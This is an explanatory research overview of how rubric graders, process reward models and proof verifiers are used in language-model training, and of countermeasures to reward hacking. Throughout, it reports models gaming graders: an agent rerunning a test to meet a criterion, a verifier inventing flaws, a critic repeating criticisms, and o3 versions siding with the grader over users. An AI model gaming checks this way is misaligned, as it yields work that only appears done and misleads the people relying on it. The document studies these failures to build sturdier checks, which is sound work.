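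Researchers have since tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never faces exactly the same rubric twice. This can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, such as padding that the rubric doesn't penalize. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial methods to find defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to detect when a model begins to exploit them.

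### Grading the steps of a solution

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct, given the steps before it. The influential early work on these models was *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, including Jan Leike. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one form of the reward for step *t* as log *q*<sub>t</sub>, where *q*<sub>t</sub> is the estimated probability that the step is correct. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities.

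Other systems use the lowest step score instead of the product. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, the product is 0.60 and the minimum is 0.95. If nine steps score 1 and one scores 0.6, the product and the minimum are both 0.6. The product therefore can't distinguish many slight doubts from one serious one. The way the solver sets out its work usually determines where steps begin and end, so it might also raise the product by merging two doubtful steps into one.

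Step scores are attractive because a check on the final answer often gives a model nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time, and then no attempt scores better than another. But Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that when they trained a model on combined step scores, the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. On difficult problems, the step grader also gave low scores to many correct solutions. They therefore used step scores only when every attempt had failed the answer check, and rewarded each attempt for its score relative to the others instead of for a high score alone. This raised average accuracy by about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a smaller one.

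The same thing happens outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with extra reward for good intermediate behaviour such as inspecting the material. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the process reward partway through training prevented most of the damage. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that could run the same test again and again to satisfy a criterion about repeated attempts to fix a program. The paper added automatic checks for such empty routines. These checks can only subtract points, so the agent can't gain any by gaming them.

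### Training a check on the grader

Proofs often have no final answer to check, so their graders matter more. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier trained for the model of the same name from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It selects which steps to focus on, with no outside rule dividing the proof.

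At first, the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its score and *s* an expert's. If the expert gave a flawed proof 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by also giving 0.5, even if it invented the flaw it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that gave the right score but invented a flaw earned nothing if the rating was 0. By the meta-verifier's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

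They then trained a proof writer against the verifier. The writer also has to grade its own proof, and its reward is

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the accuracy of its self-grade × the quality of its self-analysis).

A writer that submits a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it admits this with a sound analysis, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. The system ran many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any flaws they reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. It relies on reported flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as Wentworth's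 critics had argued about software.

This is the best evidence that a check of this kind can stay reliable while a model trains against it. With extensive searching and checking, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Experts, not the verifier, marked the final proofs. But Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on the writer's latest proofs, so the writer didn't have a fixed verifier to learn to exploit.

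Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, used a similar reward to train a verifier for university-level proofs. Their experts marked every error in a proof and separated fatal errors from slips that could easily be repaired. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that ProcessBench, an older test, asks only for the first wrong step. In a long proof, that step may be a harmless slip, and the real failure may come later. The table shows results on 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues kept out of training. Each of the last three rows adds a measure to the row above.

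| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs as examples of sound ones | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight separate checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

With so few proofs, the smaller differences may be due to chance. On a larger set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but only 55.1% with an adequate account of what was wrong, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Nearly 90% of the flawed proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues think finding such flaws requires looking at the whole argument, which a judge given only a single step cannot do.

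A critic can also game the check on its criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for matching criticisms that people had made. The model wrote far too many criticisms when the reward counted only matches, and it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism when the reward also penalised unmatched ones.

In all these cases, a model might have stumbled on behaviour that scores well, or it might have been aiming at whatever it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), also titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained them on invented documents saying that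 the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. If the documents had said only that the grader liked a certain style of code, the models might have inferred that users liked it too. Later versions sided more with the grader. The experiment wasn't about rubrics in particular, but a model with this tendency has a reason to look for criteria that are easy to satisfy without doing the work.

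### What Ought's recursive scheme did differently

In Ought's 2019 game, a judge who couldn't decide could ask a question, and a new judge would answer it with help from both experts. A judge in PaperBench or HealthBench has to answer "met" or "not met", however hard the criterion is. The people or models who wrote the rubric have already decided how finely to divide it. Splitting two-part criteria might prevent many of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but further division would help less with criteria that are hard because they require expertise.

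PaperBench's judge grades only the leaves of a deep rubric tree, and the scores above them are calculated from the leaf grades. The rubric's writers guarantee in advance that satisfying all of a node's children satisfies the node. Ought's film-review judges were also responsible for assessing whether the subclaims, if true, supported the root claim, though they sometimes got this wrong, as with the film that China had banned. When a model writes the rubric, it's possible that nobody has considered whether meeting the individual criteria satisfies the whole.

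Most of these checks also have no adversary whose job is to find the criterion where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Every criterion gets the same brief attention. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to having an adversary, because one model reports flaws and another confirms them. But the proof's author can't answer the criticism, and the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with the correct score, not for defeating the author.

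Judges today, however, usually see far more than 650 characters. A rubric grader normally reads the whole answer, so it can detect a contradiction between two paragraphs if a criterion covers contradictions.

Cost is one reason to keep the checks simple. PaperBench has an average of 416 leaves per paper. Asking three further questions about every leaf would bring the total to about 1,660 judgements per submission and, if each judgement cost the same, raise the cost from $66 to around $260. Asking them only about the ten leaves that an adversary picked out as most doubtful would add 30 questions.
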